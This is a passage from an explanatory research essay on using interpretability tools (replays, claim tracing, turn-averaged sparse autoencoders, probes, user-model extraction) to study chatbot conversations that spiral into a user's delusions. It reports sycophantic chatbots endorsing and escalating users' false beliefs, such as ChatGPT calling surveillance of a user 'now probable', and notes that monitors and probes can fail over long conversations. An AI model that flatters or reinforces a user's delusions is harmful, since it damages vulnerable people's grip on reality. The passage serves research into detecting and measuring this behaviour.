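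Because the messages were identical, the replay is good evidence that the model's internal state helped cause the endorsing replies, but we can learn little from it about what would have happened to a user. The messages came from a person or a language model imitating one, and in the replay they kept escalating as if the chatbot still agreed. Lu and colleagues found that this did not dramatically disrupt the flow of the conversation, but real people might have lost interest or argued harder after the first few cautious replies. The three models are also smaller and older than those in current products.

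### Tracing a claim back to its source

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes a method for tracing a claim in a recorded chat back to the earlier text it came from. The method scores every earlier turn by its influence on the claim, for example by the network's attention to it, and keeps up to three. If one of these is a chatbot reply, the method traces that reply in the same way, for up to eight steps.

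In one example, an airline chatbot told a customer that their travel insurance would provide a full refund. A single scoring of the conversation pointed to the previous turn, which confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance. Step-by-step tracing led to an earlier decision about eligibility, then to the customer's health reason and a database entry. On a benchmark of 3,970 such claims, this tracing raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%, depending on the model and data. Language models set the standard for a correct answer, with checks by the researchers.

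The trace always stops at a user's message, which the method treats as an external input. That makes sense for an airline's chatbot, which didn't cause the customer's illness. But in a spiral, it leaves out the chatbot's effect on the user, which is half of the loop. A trace of ChatGPT's claim that surveillance of Brooks was "now probable" might stop at his message about unwelcome attention. He wrote that message after many ChatGPT replies about codebreaking and national security, but the trace would make him look like the origin of the idea.

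Researchers could remove the stopping rule and continue through the user's messages. The method already works on transcripts written by a model other than the one doing the scoring, so it would also run on human text. But the scores would then describe how the scoring model connects the user's message with earlier replies, not how the person came to write it. They might still reveal phrases that the chatbot introduced and the user later repeated, which would suggest influence but not prove it.

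Tang, Barke and Agarwal also ran replays, in which a new model regenerated the chatbot's side of recorded conversations. So that the recorded user messages would still make sense, they generated four versions of each conversational reply and kept the one closest to the original. In one of their two datasets, they used the original reply if even the closest version was too different. Lu and colleagues wanted the replies to change, so they accepted user messages that no longer fitted. In any replay, the more an intervention changes the replies, the less we can learn from the recorded messages about what the person would have done.

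Replay also needs the complete context. When the researchers left out the original system prompt, the trace recovered the same three most influential turns in at most 8.3% of the cases they checked. An exported ChatGPT conversation may lack both the system prompt and the memories the software added. The company could fix this by keeping the full context, but outside researchers usually can't reconstruct it.

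### Summaries of whole turns

The amount of data from a long chat is another problem. A common interpretability tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of "features", each of which ideally stands for something recognizable, such as a topic or a tone. Standard sparse autoencoders work on one token at a time, so a long chat produces far more features than anyone can read.

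Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations over a whole message or reply before the autoencoder processes them. For a turn of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, the input is

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and the autoencoder rebuilds x̄ from about 128 of its 32,768 features. Averaging smooths out details that change from token to token and keeps what persists through the turn. One test reply claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features included one for confidently stating incorrect mathematical facts, while the token-level features picked up only that the reply was about numbers.

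The features can then serve as nodes in an attribution graph, where each link estimates how much a small change in one feature would change another. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, averaging reduces the nodes from about 128,000 to 5,000.

Der and colleagues tried this on a 14-turn conversation from a public collection, in which a chatbot first refused a user's requests, then complied, then produced repetitive nonsense. They ran the recorded text through Qwen-2.5-7B, which had not written it, so the graph shows how Qwen processes the conversation but may not show why the original chatbot broke down. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million links. They kept only the nodes responsible for 80% of the influence on the output, and then the links responsible for 98% of the remaining influence between nodes. That left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 links, still too many to read,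 so they followed the strongest links backwards from the nonsense by hand and grouped similar features.

The search linked the repetitive output to a feature for prompts that try to override safety rules, and linked that feature to features for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The same search with token-level features led to chemical names and a data format, which did not explain the output.

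The demonstration is promising, but it covers a single conversation, and the researchers chose which links to follow. They also checked the links in 300 other conversations by changing one feature and measuring the effect on another. The estimated and measured effects agreed fairly well, but the agreement weakened as conversations got longer, and the longest in this test had only six turns. Very long spirals would be much harder to analyze. The longest conversation in the donated logs had 5,067 messages, which would give about 2.6 million nodes before pruning and, at the same density, more than a trillion links.

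Even a perfect graph of this kind would be easy to misread. The network processes a user's message in the context of everything before it, so the graph can contain links from an earlier reply to features of the user's next message. These links describe how the earlier reply changed the network's processing of a message the person had already written, but they can be mistaken for the chatbot's influence on the person.

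### Probes and the model's picture of its user

Researchers often use probes to look for specific information in a model. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the model's activations. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect whether a model had been given enough information to answer a question. They trained the probes on single questions and tested them on 423 conversations in which the user revealed a task bit by bit.

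Each probe's score is how often it ranked a random case with missing information above a random complete one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probes had worked best on single questions at the middle and late layers, but on conversations their scores at those layers were between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models. A score well below 0.5 means the signal had roughly reversed. In 74% to 98% of conversations, a probe would have classified the information as complete too early, usually by one or two turns.

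New probes trained on the conversations scored about 0.93, mostly because conversations usually become complete towards the end. In comparisons limited to cases at the same turn, the scores fell to between 0.76 and 0.86. A classifier that just counted words in the user's messages did about as well, so it is unclear whether the probes detected anything deeper than the wording.

These probes test for missing information rather than beliefs, but their failure is relevant to monitoring spirals. A sycophancy detector that works on single prompts might not work after 200 turns. Researchers can fix this by training and testing their tools on long conversations, so the failure isn't evidence that internals are inherently insufficient.

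A model's internals could perhaps cover the person's side of the loop if they represent how convinced the user is. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B that identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 91% to 98%, and they took this as evidence of an internal user model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines these results with a classifier that uses only short sequences of words and letters from the conversation. Given only the user's messages, it reached 91% to 98%, about the same as the probes. The probes' high accuracy therefore can't show that the model represents its user, though the model may well do so.

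Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, have better evidence because they changed the model's picture of the user and observed the effect. They first asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation and recorded the probability of each answer. They treat these probabilities as the model's beliefs about the user. They then trained a small add-on that compresses the activations from the conversation into 128 numbers and inserts them into a second copy of the model. The second copy never sees the conversation but has to give the same answers, so any information it has about the user must come through those 128 numbers.

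Editing those numbers changed 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the user to the intended value, compared with 21% for editing the ordinary activations directly and 13% for a random change. The edits were not very precise, since answers about other traits also changed 37% of the time. Edits that changed the user's apparent intent also changed whether a model refused the same harmful request.

A chatbot's replies to a deluded user could likewise depend on how it represents that user. Holmov and colleagues included traits such as the user's trust in AI and whether they are seeking the truth, which are fairly close to what matters in a spiral. Their work could be extended to track how convinced the user seems of a particular theory. This would require natural conversations, because probes trained on explicit statements about the user scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar statements but only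 about 0.4 on natural chats.

However good this method becomes, it won't replace evidence from the person. As Holmov and colleagues point out, it captures the model's representation of the user, which may be wrong. The activations also can't contain more information about a particular user than the context they are computed from, a limit known as the data-processing inequality. A probe might reveal a pattern in the text that a human reader would miss, but it couldn't detect a doubt that left no trace in what Brooks typed.

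### What remains of the two claims

The weak claim, that internals can't fully explain a change in belief, still holds. The factorization shows that they leave out the person's choice of messages and the step from the conversation to the belief. The internals and the full context could still, in principle, be enough to explain a chatbot's replies in a recorded conversation. But they become less sufficient for predicting a new conversation with each turn, because every message that nobody predicted changes all the contexts after it.

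The difficulties with long conversations should not count as support for this claim. Probes that fail after several turns, graphs that are too large to read, and replays without the system prompt are shortcomings of current methods or records. Better methods and records could overcome them, but an analysis of the model's internals would still leave out the person.

The model's internals can help explain why some conversations spiral and others don't. Capping changed the replies to a deluded user even though the user's messages stayed the same. But users of one version of a chatbot share the same weights, so the weights can't explain the differences between those users.

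### Measuring both sides and combining them

The factorization suggests that researchers could study the loop in parts. They could measure how the chatbot responds to a wide range of contexts, separately measure how people respond to a wide range of replies, and combine the results to predict whole conversations.

The simple experiments for estimating the chatbot's side of the loop gain should also vary how supportive its earlier replies were, independently of how confident the user seems. In real chats the two rise together, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbot is mirroring the user or staying consistent with its own earlier replies. The contexts should vary in length too, and include the system prompt and stored memories. Interpretability can help explain the measured responses and predict how they will change after retraining or capping.

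On the person's side, the researchers would need to record what participants write as well as how sure they are. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), which is about personalizing replies, offers a suitable structure by dividing the user's side into two parts:

- P(s(t) | s(t−1), a(t−1)), how the user's hidden state s changes after the system's action a
- P(o(t) | s(t)), how that state shows in the user's words o

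The division suits delusions because someone can be convinced of an idea without mentioning it. In a study of belief, *s* would include the person's confidence and *a* would be the chatbot's reply.

An example with invented numbers shows what combining the two sides adds to a replay. A chatbot gives a supportive reply to 90% of confident messages and 50% of doubtful ones. Its user writes a confident message after 90% of supportive replies and 40% of sceptical ones. The company then alters the chatbot so that it supports 50% of confident messages and 30% of doubtful ones. The table gives the long-run percentages.

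| | Original chatbot | Altered chatbot, replayed messages | Altered chatbot, live user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive replies | 83 | 46 | 42 |
| Confident messages | 81 | 81 | 61 |

The replay captures most of the chatbot's improvement but slightly underestimates it, because the recorded messages are more confident than the ones a live user would write to the altered chatbot. It can't show any improvement in the user. If a user became more confident when contradicted, the replay would instead overestimate the chatbot's improvement.

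Ko and Geiping found that where a chatbot ended up when it talked to a copy of itself only partly predicted where it would end up with a different partner. That end point describes only one course of events. Predicting what a new pair will do requires measuring how each side responds to the wide range of things the other might do.

The predictions would then need testing on new conversations between people and the chatbot. If both sets of measurements predicted the next turn well but the combined prediction was wrong, the conversations had probably reached contexts that the experiments didn't cover, or something outside the chat was affecting the person. Small errors would also compound, so an error of 1% per turn in how fast a belief grows would become a factor of 2.7 after 100 turns. The method could therefore give a reasonable estimate of how many conversations will escalate, but not of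 how one person's belief will develop over three weeks.

The measurements of people are likely to be the weakest part, because they can't ethically involve real delusions. A volunteer with a mistaken idea about traffic lights may respond very differently from someone who has barely slept for a week and thinks they have made a historic discovery.
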